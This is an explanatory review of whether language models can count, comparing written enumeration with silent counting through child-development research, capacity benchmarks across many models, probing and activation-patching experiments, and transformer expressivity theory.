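# Counting by writing items out: whether language models that enumerate in their visible reasoning have learned to count

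## What is written enumeration, and what would show that a model can count?

Written enumeration is counting by writing the items out one after another, with or without a number beside each. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can count this way before they give a total, or they can give the total alone, which is called a silent count here. For example, a model asked how many r's are in "strawberry" may answer immediately, or it may write "1. s, 2. t, 3. r" and so on to "10. y", note each r, and then answer three.

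In August 2024 the silent version of this question became a public joke because ChatGPT and other chatbots kept answering "two". Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) collected screenshots and press pieces, including an exchange in which ChatGPT stuck to two r's after the user had spelled the word out. A model that fails the silent question often succeeds when it writes the letters out. The list may bring out a counting skill the model already has, or the skill may exist only while there is a list to work on.

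### Tokens, passes and traces

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often several letters long. The word "strawberry" may be one token or a few, and in an example from *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024), the first token is "str". Tokens do not spell out their letters, and that alone is enough to make some letter counts wrong, even without a mistake in the counting itself.

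The model produces each token with one forward pass, which runs its input through a fixed number of layers. If it replies "3" straight after the question, it produces that digit in a single forward pass. If it lists ten numbered letters first, it makes dozens of passes, and the input to each includes the text from the earlier passes.

During a pass, the model holds a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, at every token position after every layer. Zhang and colleagues use the example of counting the letter a in "aababaa". The hidden state at the final letter may or may not encode that five a's have appeared. Researchers look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from hidden states. To test whether this information affects the answer, they can use activation patching, in which they replace hidden states in one run with those from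 another, such as a run on a string with four a's, and see whether the answer changes.

A trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. Many models have a thinking mode, a setting in which they write a trace before they answer. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) use two model families, Qwen3 and Gemma-4, in which the same weights run with the mode on or off. With it off, the model answers a counting question with only something like "Total: 8". With it on, the model first writes a trace that goes through the eight items. Thinking mode differs from written enumeration, because a trace can leave the items unlisted, and a model with thinking off will write a list if the prompt asks for one. Shan and colleagues also test that prompted variant.

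### Four tasks under one name

Experimenters who write about "counting" set models rather different problems, and a result on one of them need not carry over to the others.

Letter counting includes the "strawberry" problem and its relatives. Zhang and colleagues generate random strings of 10 to 40 letters and ask how often one letter occurs. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, send one letter per conversational turn, usually 40 in all, and ask which of two target letters came up more often. Their task can be solved with a single running total that starts at zero, goes up by one for letter A, goes down by one for letter B, and doesn't change for any other letter. The answer is A if the total ends above zero and B if it ends below.

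Counting the items in a word list means counting whole words, so the letters inside a token don't matter. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) uses such lists, including some that repeat only the word "apple".

Shan and colleagues test models on counting items that lie far apart. They scatter 1 to 20 short records, each with a city and a score, through a passage of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens from a source such as Paul Graham's essays, and ask how many records the passage contains. Much of the difficulty is in finding the records.

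Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, ask a model to count the identical symbols in strings such as "a, a, a", at every length in ascending order, and mark each reply as exactly right or not. From the replies they compute a counting capacity, the length up to which the model gives the exact count more often than not. They use all the replies to find the cutoff that best separates a range of lengths where more than half the answers are exactly right from a range where fewer than half are, so an isolated mistake at a short length does not determine the capacity.

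For written enumeration, the most important difference between these tasks is whether the items have anchors, which are features that distinguish one item in the input from the others, so that a written number can be tied back to it. If a record names a city, the name is an anchor. The r's in "strawberry" look alike but have different neighbours, which helps. Identical a's in a run have no anchors. A model can write "37", but, as Dai and Fan point out, it cannot tie that number back to the a it was counting. A person working on paper would solve this by marking each a with a pencil.

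### The operations of counting

Counting any set of items exactly by enumeration takes four operations. The counter has to find the next item, mark it so that it is counted only once, add one to the tally, and report the final tally as the total. In the numbered list for "strawberry", the model finds the letters by moving along the word, marks each one as done by copying it out, and adds one to the tally for each of the three r's before repeating the tally as its answer. Errors in different operations can produce the same wrong answer. A reply of "two" could come from a skipped r, a tally that failed to advance, or a correct tally of three that the model misreported.

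This breakdown adapts an analysis of children's counting. In *The Child's Understanding of Number* (1978), the psychologists Rochel Gelman and C. R. Gallistel set out three principles for how to count, which Sarnecka and Carey (2008) quote in *How Counting Represents Number*. The one-to-one principle is that each item gets exactly one number word. The stable-order principle is that the number words come in the same order in every count. The cardinal principle is that the word for the last item also gives the size of the set.

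Finding and marking both follow from the one-to-one principle. Thompson explains in *The principal counting principles* that a child must keep dividing the collection into items that already have a number name and items that do not, and must update this division after every item. Advancing the number follows from the stable-order principle. The words used hardly matter, so a child who always counts three things as "two, one, three" follows the principle but has not learned the usual sequence. Gelman therefore did not base the case for young children's counting on their ability to recite the number words.

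Gelman and Gallistel added two principles, abstraction and order-irrelevance. Abstraction means the procedure applies to any collection, including sounds and imaginary objects. Order-irrelevance means a count may start anywhere, as long as it includes every item once. Both are relevant to models because they describe a procedure that does not depend on what is being counted.

In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) turn the principles into measurements for models that count objects in images. Their software lets a model place numbered tags on a picture, then compares the tags with the true positions of the objects. An object without a tag is an omission, a second tag on the same object is a duplicate, and a tag on nothing is a phantom. A final answer that differs from the number of tags breaks the cardinal principle. The design does not test only one operation, advancing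 the number, because the software supplies the next number itself. Jia and colleagues use the principles as a theory of measurement and do not claim that a model develops as a child does.

### Why a correct recital is not enough

Gelman and Gallistel held that even two-year-olds grasp the counting principles intuitively and that their mistakes come from clumsy execution. In *Children's Understanding of Counting* (1990), Karen Wynn tested a version of this claim by asking children to give her a certain number of objects. Some children, whom she called counters, counted the objects out and did about as well with large numbers as with small ones. Others, the grabbers, could give one, two or perhaps three objects correctly, but took an arbitrary handful for any larger number. A grabber might then count the handful aloud, "one, two, three, four, five", and still be unable to correct it when told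 that the request was for four. *Thirty Years of the Give-N Task* (Wege, Bourque and colleagues, 2025) reviews the method and the literature that followed.

A child can go through the counting routine without using it to find out how many things there are. Asking "how many?" after a count doesn't reliably show whether the child understands this use either. Sarnecka and Carey describe a "last-word rule", in which some children have learned to reply with the last number word they said, apparently without taking it as the size of the set. In their study of 73 children aged two to four, many of those who could produce only small sets on request still recited and pointed well, and gave the last word as the answer. Thompson cites a 2004 variant by Bermejo and colleagues in which children counted five objects starting from "three", and many said there were seven.

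The tests can also fail people who can count. When Gelman asked undergraduates how many blocks there were in a set of 18, all of them counted but only one repeated the last number, and nobody would conclude that the rest lacked the cardinal principle. The line between grabbers and counters is also somewhat less sharp than Wynn's terms suggest, since Wege and colleagues report later work on children who manage "five" but fail at "six" or "seven".

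A language model that can count would write a tidy numbered list with the right total at the bottom, but so would one that had only learned the form of such lists and a last-word rule. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the list.

### Acquired or externalized

A model that counts well in writing may have either acquired the skill or externalized it. If it has acquired the skill, it has its own counting procedure, which works on items in general, and writing makes that procedure more reliable. If it has externalized the skill, it performs only small local steps, such as copying the next item and writing "eight" after "seven", while the text records its place and the running total. Without the text, it would have no counting procedure.

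| Test | If the skill is acquired | If the skill is externalized |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a silent count | Exact well beyond small sets, though perhaps less reliable than in writing | Exact for small or familiar sets, rough or wrong beyond them |
| Change the symbol or the length | The symbol makes no difference; accuracy holds as the set grows | Accuracy varies with the tokens and anchors that the items provide |
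| Edit the trace | The total survives the edit, or the model repairs the text | The total follows the edited text |
| Leave the method open | The model enumerates when a silent count would be unreliable | The model enumerates on a cue, such as an instruction to list |

None of these tests is conclusive. A model may miscount letters silently only because tokenization obscures spelling, and it may answer correctly from memory, since the number of r's in "strawberry" has been widely discussed online since 2024. There is also disagreement over whether a skill that requires writing belongs to the model, given that people who do long division on paper are considered able to do it.

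Changing the symbol is a sharp test of whether a model can count. Dai and Fan reason that a counter that worked on abstract items would count any symbol equally well. This is a testable form of Gelman and Gallistel's abstraction principle, because swapping "a" for another character, or a comma for another delimiter, doesn't change the arithmetic. Length is a weaker test when the model may write, although a long count made without writing would rule out a purely external procedure. With writing, such a procedure can in principle continue for as long as the items have anchors and the model has room to write, so a long written count could come from either the procedure or a learned ability to count.

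Suppose a trace for "strawberry" tallies the r's as one, two, three, and an experimenter changes "three" to "four" before the model answers. An answer of four would mean that the model took the total from the written tally. An answer of three is harder to interpret, since the model might have kept its own count or reread the word. Experimenters therefore try to control what information the model can use to answer. Shan and colleagues hold a finished trace fixed and blank out the hidden states of either the original records or the trace to see which the answer depends on. Jia and colleagues secretly remove one correct tag from the image, or add one to an object that had none, and check whether the stated total changes. Even a total that follows the edit does not rule out understanding, since a person who can count may also rely on a tally without knowing it was altered.

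The fourth test comes closest to Wynn's. Wynn classed children as counters if they responded to the request by counting, even if they miscounted, because they saw counting as the way to fulfill it. Sarnecka, Goldman and Slusser (2015) note that children who grab do not use the result of a count even when an adult tells them to count. The equivalent in a model would be switching from answering at once to listing, without being told to, at roughly the set size where its silent counts start to go wrong. Thinking mode makes this switch harder to interpret because a model in that mode writes something before nearly every answer, so the informative cases are those in which the model could have answered immediately but did not.

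The four tests may well give different results. A model could keep an exact internal count of six items but depend entirely on writing the items out to count sixty. Each description would then be right for part of the range.

### Construction and readout

Xue and colleagues distinguish two hypotheses about what the writing does to the count. According to the construction hypothesis, thinking forms a count that the direct answer lacked, using additional steps to total items scattered across the input. According to the readout hypothesis, the count already exists after the model has read the input, and thinking improves how the answer uses it. If a model directly answers that "strawberry" has two r's, the readout hypothesis implies that its hidden states already represent the correct count of three, while the construction hypothesis implies that they don't until the model works through the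 letters.

Xue and colleagues compare direct answers with answers given after thinking by starting both from the same conversation history. The model receives the letters one by one, and the researchers fix its reply to "WAIT" at every step before the last. After the final letter, the model answers directly in one branch and thinks before answering in the other. Any systematic difference between the branches must therefore arise after the last letter arrives.

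These hypotheses do not correspond exactly to the acquired and externalized descriptions. Readout favours an acquired skill, because under it the model has a count before it writes anything. Construction is compatible with either description. The model might build the total on the page as a written tally, or in its hidden states while it writes, using the list only to bring up one item after another. A list without numbers helps distinguish these cases, since it contains no written tally for the answer to copy.

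A probe can help decide between construction and readout. As Shan and colleagues explain, though, a probe that accurately predicts the count from hidden states shows only that the probe can extract the information, not that the model's answer depends on it. Activation patching can test for that dependence. Hidden states might also carry a count precise enough to tell five items from fifteen but not fourteen from fifteen. In that case, the model could read out the rough size but would have to construct the exact number.

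## How well do models count without writing, and where does the silent count fail?

Most language models can count a short row of identical items without writing anything down, but most lose the exact count before a hundred. The broadest evidence comes from Dai and Fan, who measured the counting capacity of 205 models. They gave each model rows of identical items but no counting tools, and told it to return only one integer.

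### From right and wrong replies to a capacity

In each scan, Dai and Fan ask about every length once, starting from one item. To locate the capacity, they fit two rates to the right and wrong replies. The model is exactly right at a rate p₁ up to some length and at a rate p₂ beyond it, where p₁ must be above one half and p₂ below. Suppose a scan covers n lengths and the cut comes after the first k of them. If c₁ replies are right before the cut and c₂ after it, the best estimates are p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k), and the log-likelihood of the whole record is

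ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂).

The counting capacity is the length at which a cut gives the highest value.

For example, take a model that answers correctly from 1 to 12 items, except for a slip at 7, and wrongly from 13 to 20. A cut after 12 gives a log-likelihood of about −3.4, while a cut after 6 gives about −9.1, so the capacity is 12. A single rate for all twenty lengths would give −13.8. Dai and Fan accept a cut only if its log-likelihood exceeds that of the single rate by more than ln n, which is 3.0 here. The cut after 12 exceeds it by about 10.

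Isolated slips are common. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model was exactly right again at some length beyond its first wrong answer. Guessing doesn't help a model much, because an answer that is off by one counts as wrong. Dai and Fan calculate that a model guessing among four values around the true count would have less than one chance in a thousand of appearing to count up to 49.

### Fifty items in the median measurement

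The 205 models gave 296 measurements because many ran once with thinking mode on and once with it off. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. No model came near the scans' upper limit of 3,000 items.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 reached the record of 627 with thinking on, so that count was not silent. The highest capacity with thinking off was 618, for Claude Opus 4.6, but that model may also have done some of its counting in writing. Dai and Fan asked for a bare integer but did not force one, and 35% of this model's replies departed from the format. Across all the models, the most common departures were blank replies and step-by-step counting. Claude Opus 4.1 is better evidence of silent counting, because it reached 580 with thinking off and only 5% of its replies departed from the format. A few models can therefore count several hundred identical items silently. Thinking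 mode makes little difference to the typical model on this task, since the median change was zero across the 77 models that Dai and Fan could compare in both settings.

Newer models do not reliably count better. The median capacity was 35 for the four models released in 2023, 27 for those from 2024, 44 for 2025 and 56 for 2026. From the 2023 group to the 2026 group, the median context window (the amount of text a model can take in) grew about 80-fold. In Anthropic's Opus line, capacity with thinking off fell from 618 in version 4.6 to 158 in 4.7 and 133 in 4.8, even though scores on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles rose over the same releases. Exact counting evidently doesn't improve automatically as models get better overall. Size does seem to help, since among 103 models with public parameter counts, the rank correlation between total parameters and capacity was 0.69.

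As lists get longer, accuracy drops suddenly near a model's limit. The two-rate fit cannot establish this, because it would put a sharp break in a gradual decline too, so Dai and Fan rescanned ten models five times each around their limits and pooled the replies. Accuracy typically fell from 80% to 20% over a range about a tenth the size of the model's capacity. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with thinking off, was still right at least 80% of the time at 205 items, but at most 20% of the time by 216. A tally that picked up small random errors along the way would have become unreliable more gradually.

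Dai and Fan tested whether models reach the right count but fail to write it correctly as a number with several digits. They asked for the answer in other forms and found no consistent difference across models. GPT-5.4 had a capacity of 212 in ordinary digits, 193 in English words, 212 in separated digits and 203 when it gave only the last digit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, did better in the other forms, with capacities between 77 and 100, compared with 60 in ordinary digits.

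### The symbol and the delimiter change the capacity

An abstract counter would have the same capacity for any symbol. Dai and Fan tested 16 models with eleven combinations of item and delimiter, and found that the capacity of a single model could change severalfold. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 counted the letter a up to 89 when commas separated the items, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. That model had thinking on, but silent counts show the same effect. These are the capacities of five models that answered immediately:

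| Model | "a", comma | "b", comma | "aa", comma | "汉", comma | "a", space | "a", section sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 214 | 171 | 219 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 132 | 137 | 72 | 45 | 128 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55 | 64 | 5 | 65 | 50 | 18 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 38 | 38 | 44 | 28 | 16 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 42 | 28 | 32 | 11 | 17 |

Repeated scans of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so only large differences in the table are meaningful. The order of difficulty varies between models. The section sign cuts GPT-5.4's capacity to a sixth of what it is with commas but barely changes Claude Haiku 4.5's. Plain spaces cut Claude Haiku 4.5's capacity to a third of its comma level. Across all 176 scans, the number of tokens per item explained only about 1% of the variation within models.

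Dai and Fan also give a reason not to overstate the effect of format. When they broke down the variance in log capacity, differences between models accounted for 77% and differences between encodings for 6%. The remaining 18% combines noise with the ways particular models react to particular encodings. This is good evidence for treating capacity as a property of the model, but weaker evidence for an abstract counter, because the shares depend on which models are compared. The median capacities of these 16 models ranged from 12 to 295, so even a severalfold change between encodings within one model accounts for little of the total variance. Among six open-weight models with more similar capacities, the model accounted for 39% and the encoding for 30%.

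The dependence on format is evidence against a procedure that treats every item as the same "one more" and then adds, but it doesn't show which operation fails. A model could keep a tally that ignores the symbol and still miss items because it separates them less reliably at a § than at a comma. However, GPT-5.4 counts correctly with section signs up to about thirty items, so it can read the sign, and its errors depend on the combination of symbol and length.

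Small models are similarly sensitive on lists of only ten items. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model from 2024, answered 8 for ten copies of "apple", "cat" or "X", but correctly answered 10 for ten copies of the digit 1 or 0. The larger Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 for ten apples separated by spaces, but 10 when they were separated by commas, line breaks or vertical bars. Phrasing the question as "how many" also produced the right answer.

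Alibaba's 2024 models Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave the correct count for a list of ten apples. When a banana replaced one apple in the middle of the list, they answered 10 and 8, respectively, instead of 9. Their correct answers for the uniform list therefore do not show that they were checking each item and counting the apples.

### Models have their own wrong answers

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models, mostly from 2024, the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items and asked how many items each list contained. The models' errors looked quite different, which suggests that silent counting doesn't fail for one simple reason, such as too many tokens, since that should lead different models to make similar mistakes.

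On lists of common words, Qwen 2.5-32B correctly counted every list of 10 items, 5% of lists of 11, 75% of lists of 12, 25% of lists of 13, 85% of lists of 14 and no lists of 15. When a long list had an odd number of items, it tended to answer with a neighbouring even number, giving 12 for 11 and 14 for 15. Gemma 2 27B showed a weaker form of the same pattern. OLMo 2 32B's errors were concentrated on a few middling numbers, such as 8, 9 and 11. When Llama 3.1-70B miscounted common words, its answer was too low 99% of the time.

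These habits are distinctive enough that a classifier could identify the model from 40 of its wrong answers 93% of the time, against 14% by chance. Models in the same family don't always share them. The smaller Gemma 2 9B doesn't prefer even numbers, and it gives the same middling number for the longer lists, which happens to be correct for some odd lengths.

Part of the pattern comes from post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, Qwen 2.5-32B was 47 percentage points more accurate on long even lists of common words than on long odd ones. In the assistant version, the gap was 77 points. OLMo's bias toward middling numbers also grew stronger through successive training stages. Ait Hou and colleagues looked for the training data responsible but did not find it.

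Tokenization doesn't explain the errors well. All seven models counted random strings such as "7nyh5" more accurately than common words, even though the strings took about four times as many tokens. Qwen 2.5-32B's accuracy was 70% on words and 92% on random strings. Ait Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the random strings are also more distinctive, which may make them easier to keep apart. The result shows that more tokens don't always make counting harder, but the input could still cause difficulty in other ways.

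One of the seven models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, did not count silently. It is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to reason like its larger R1 model. Ait Hou and colleagues let it write out its reasoning and took the first integer after that as its answer. It still made the odd-to-even error. Across all kinds of list, its accuracy was 39 points higher on long even lengths than on long odd ones, compared with 40 points for Qwen 2.5-32B. On common words, its overall accuracy was 45%, compared with 70% for Qwen 2.5-32B.

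So writing a trace does not by itself remove the error. This result doesn't show that enumeration fails, because Ait Hou and colleagues never told this model to list the items and do not report whether its traces listed them. When they told three of the other models to list the items, the gap between even and odd lengths almost disappeared.

When models count letters, their answers follow cruder patterns. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models from 2024, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on completing sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". Across the 10,000 prompts, the right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and each model answered in a single forward pass. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from random guessing. Before post-training, the Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered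 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. Most of the post-trained versions alternated between 1 and 2 and were right about 40% of the time.

A model that always answers 1 may have no count and give that answer by default, or it may have the right count, which the default then overrides. Its answers are the same in both cases, so researchers have to examine its hidden states to tell which is true.

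### The right count is often readable behind a wrong answer

Datta and colleagues trained a linear probe for each letter to read its count from the hidden state at the last token of the word. At most layers, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on words they had not been trained on, and they could recover the count even when the model's own answer was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy was consistently below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, so some of the information had evidently not reached that token.

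Datta and colleagues then used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to hidden states from earlier layers to estimate roughly the most likely answer at each layer. The final layer raised the probability of the habitual answer by about 30% in Qwen2.5-3B and about 7% in Llama-3.2-3B. They conclude that the models encode the correct count and that a few late components suppress it. The larger and post-trained models showed much the same pattern.

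Ait Hou and colleagues find a similar mismatch for lists. They recorded the hidden state at the answer position for 520 lists of common words, 40 at each length, and trained a linear probe to predict the number of items. On the lists that a model got wrong, the probe's rounded prediction was right 85 to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Excluding the model that wrote traces does not change this range. Probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 7% of the time. The mismatch is greatest for Qwen 2.5-32B on lists of 11, where the probe was right 85% of the time and the model 5%.

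Llama-3.2-1B kept answering 8 when counting repeated words, although a probe predicted the count almost perfectly from the first layer onward (R² above 0.99). The logit lens traced the 8 to the feed-forward block of layer 14 of 16, the part of the layer that processes each token position separately. In the three models that failed on repeated words, the wrong answer settled 85 to 93% of the way through the network.

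All three studies favour the readout hypothesis, at least for counts up to about 15. If the probes are detecting a count that the model itself has formed, the model fails between forming that count and giving its answer.

### A readable count need not be a used count

The main objection is that a probe can succeed by detecting something that rises with the count, even if the model doesn't use it as a count. For repeated words, the probe had only 13 prompts, containing 3 to 15 copies of the same word. Longer prompts always had higher counts, so a probe that detected prompt length would have done just as well. In the examples of common-word lists that Ait Hou and colleagues give, every word is a single token, so a probe could also get the number of items from the position of the last word.

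A linear probe may also do some of the counting itself, because it computes a weighted sum and counting is largely addition. Suppose the hidden state at the end of "apple" records separately that one part of the word contains a p and that another part contains a second p. A probe trained on the letter p can learn to add the two, even if the model never does. Datta and colleagues tested the probe on unseen words, which rules out memorization of particular words but not this possibility.

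Dai and Fan tried to separate count from length. They mixed the target item with distractors, varied the number of targets and the total length independently, and asked six open-weight models for the number of targets. Linear probes could read both quantities from the hidden states, along nearly perpendicular directions, so the hidden states contain a count that is not simply the length. On this harder task, though, the probes mostly could not find an exact count. They were within one of the right number in 43 to 86% of trials, depending on the model, and exactly right in only 19 to 29%. The models' own immediate answers were exactly right 10 to 48% of the time, even though there were far fewer targets than they could count in a uniform row. The probe was exactly right more often than the model in three of the six models and less often in the other three.

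Attempts to remove the late suppression raise further doubts. If a late block overwrites the right answer, disabling it should restore that answer, but in Llama-3.2-1B it never did. With the output of the layer 14 block set to zero, the model answered 7, 8 or 16 for lists of 8 to 15 words, and was wrong every time. The logit lens had already shown 12 as the top-ranked number before that block at all these lengths, so except on 12-word lists, the block was replacing one wrong answer with another.

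Llama-3.2-3B gives better evidence of a hidden count. With the output of a late block replaced by its average over other prompts, the model answered 8, 9, 11, 11 and 13 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 words. Each answer was within one of the correct count, whereas the unaltered model answered 14 for lists of ten or more words.

Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a late feed-forward block. This corrected 20% of the errors on long odd lists in Qwen 2.5-32B, 25% in Qwen 2.5-14B and 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, even though all three make the same odd-to-even mistake. In Qwen, the change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Adjusting the hidden state directly could also change Gemma's answers, but on a sample of lists Gemma had been getting right, accuracy fell from 100% to 35%. Releasing a suppressed count should not damage so many correct answers, so these edits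 look more like a shift from one bias to another.

### Where the model reads its count

Dai and Fan also tested whether the same six open-weight models, which have 20 to 120 billion parameters, base their answers on the count that a probe can read from their hidden states. As long as a model was within its capacity, the rounded output of a probe at the last token of the prompt matched the true count 69 to 96% of the time in the early layers. They moved the hidden state along the probe's direction so that it would indicate a different count. This should have changed the answer if the model was using that quantity, but it had practically no effect in any of the models.

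By the end of the network, the hidden state at that token carries the answer, but not along the probe's direction. When Dai and Fan replaced the entire final-layer state with one from a prompt with a different count, the first token of the answer followed the replacement in all 20 trials for each model. It still did so when they reset the component along the probe's direction to its original value. The part of the state that determines the answer lies mostly in the directions that the output step uses to score possible answer tokens. Those directions work the same way when a model copies a number from the prompt or looks one up, so models use them to produce numbers in general.

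Despite the null result at the last token, the model might use the readable count somewhere earlier, so Dai and Fan shifted the running count in the hidden states of the items themselves. A shift of three, for example, would make each later item in the row carry a count three higher than before. In three of the six models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma-4-26b), the answer moved in the same direction by 0.2 to 0.5 for every unit of the shift, but only at middle layers. Random changes of the same size mostly had little effect, although at one of the responsive layers in gpt-oss-20b a random change produced more than half the movement. In the other three models the shift did almost nothing, and the researchers may have missed the right layers or the right form of the count.

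In the models that respond, the count seems to build up across the items, and the model reads it from them partway through the network and passes the result to the last token only later. That would make the count at the last token a by-product and explain why a probe can read it there even though changing it has no effect.

Another experiment tested whether the models add to this running count. Dai and Fan ran two rows of different lengths, copied the hidden states of the last few items of one into the end of the other, and then added new items. Suppose the states come from the end of a row of 20, the receiving row has 12 items, and 5 more follow. A model that recounts the text should answer 17, and one that continues from the copied count should answer 25. Gpt-oss-20b gave exactly the continued count in 10 of 13 cases, Gemma-4-26b in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Copying a row's own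 states back into it did not change the answer.

This is the strongest evidence that any of these models has learned a counting procedure. The states of the last 8 to 12 items hold a tally, new items add to it, and the answer depends on it, without any written step. But the evidence covers only three models, and Dai and Fan could not examine the internal states of the models that count silently into the hundreds, because those models are closed.

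The tally also stops working at about the point where the answers go wrong. Beyond each model's capacity, shifting the count across the items moved the answer by at most 0.1 per unit. The probes still picked up some increase with length in the early layers, but they gave the exact count at most 11% of the time, less often than the models did.

The probe result alone would not prove that the exact count has gone, because Dai and Fan trained these probes only on lengths within the capacity. A probe that Ait Hou and colleagues trained on lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 10 for every longer list, although a probe trained on the full range could read the longer counts well. But the shifts failed too, so the models probably have no exact silent count to read out for long rows, and writing would have to construct one.

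## Why should writing the items out help a model count?

In principle, a language model can produce an exact count in one forward pass, without writing anything. Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, in which every token position collects information from other positions, followed by a feed-forward block. Attention can do most of the counting.

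### How one forward pass can count

An attention head gives each position a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and returns the weighted average of the numbers at those positions. Suppose it weights n positions equally, and each position holds a 1 if its token is the target and a 0 otherwise. If k of the n tokens are targets, the head returns k/n.

The model also needs n to turn that fraction into a count. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, get it from a special token added to the start of the input. A number that is 1 at the special token and 0 everywhere else averages to 1/n, and dividing k/n by 1/n gives k. If a model read "strawberry" one letter at a time after such a token, there would be 11 positions. The average would be 3/11 for the letter r and 1/11 for the special token, and their ratio is 3.

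Transformers have no division step, but two constructions avoid the need for one. In Chiang and Cholak's construction, position i also holds the number i/n. The feed-forward block compares k/n with i/n at all positions at once, and its output is nonzero only at position k, where the two match. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, instead use layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales a hidden state to a fixed size. The pairs (3/11, 1/11) and (3/40, 1/40) point in the same direction, so rescaling makes them identical, and a count of three has the same representation in a short input as in a long one.

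In models that read from left to right, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) show that with equal attention weights, a single layer gives every position i its own running count, divided by i + 1. They build a small programming language on this operation and prove that its programs translate into transformers with ordinary attention, for inputs of any length. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove that one pass can also do arithmetic on several counts, such as checking whether the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's.

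A drawback of averaging is that it needs precision. In an input of n tokens, the fractions for counts of k and k + 1 differ by only 1/n. Many language models use a 16-bit number format called bf16, which stores values between one half and one in steps of 1/256. Beyond 256 tokens, a single number in this format can't separate all neighbouring counts, although a model can spread a count over several numbers. With a fixed number of bits, even the attention weights round to zero once the input is long enough, as Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) note in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* Theorists therefore usually let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length, to roughly 10 bits for a thousand tokens and 20 for a million.

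A row of identical items makes this problem worse. If every token is "a", the fraction of "a" tokens is 1 at any length. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with neither position information nor left-to-right attention cannot count its tokens. A start token helps, since its share of the average is 1/(n + 1) for n items, but one more item changes that share by only about 1/n².

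### Does the class TC⁰ rule counting out?

Theorists often compare the power of a forward pass with that of a Boolean circuit. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that the comparison works because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and each layer handles all positions in parallel. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, where the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

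Transformers whose precision grows only logarithmically cannot solve problems outside TC⁰ if they answer without written steps. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends this upper bound to precision far beyond what is practical.

Counting is in TC⁰, so placing transformers in that class, as Zhang and colleagues do, does not support their conclusion that transformers cannot count using their hidden states alone. Adding constant 1s or 0s to the inputs of a majority gate makes it test whether at least t of the original inputs are 1. For "strawberry", ten such gates can test in parallel for at least one r, at least two, and so on up to ten. Only the first three output 1. The next layers can identify the count as three because "at least three" is true and "at least four" is false. A longer word needs more gates but no more layers. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer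 Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) uses the fact that majority gates can simulate exact counting to show that TC⁰ circuits can recognize a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s.

Zhang and colleagues' argument does apply to item-by-item counting, which they call inductive. Such a counter starts at zero and gets each new total from the previous one, so forty items take forty sequential steps. A model with a fixed number of layers will run out of steps if the input is long enough. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Chiang and Cholak's hand-set weights avoid this problem, but object that the method is not inductive and that ordinary training doesn't find it. That is a reasonable point about how models learn to count, but it does not show that a forward pass cannot produce the total.

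Counting doesn't require sequential steps because the order of the items doesn't affect the total, so the additions can happen in parallel. Order does matter when the task is to follow a ball under one of five cups as someone swaps them. Merrill and Sabharwal explain that transformers without written steps cannot simulate every sequential process of this kind unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a complexity class that contains it, which most theorists doubt.

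Fixed precision also places a theoretical limit on counting. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers with a fixed number of bits are limited to AC⁰, a class of circuits without majority gates. AC⁰ circuits provably cannot compute majority, so no model with fixed precision can count inputs of every length in one pass. The theorem does not give the length at which a particular model will fail.

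A transformer may also fail to learn a method it could carry out. Chiang and Cholak built a transformer that determines whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and it made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. Transformers trained on the task did not learn it. One likely reason is that changing a single symbol always changes the right answer, but in a string of length n it shifts the network's output by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Sälzer and colleagues point out that transformers do learn to tell whether a string has more a's than b's, which rarely depends on a single symbol.

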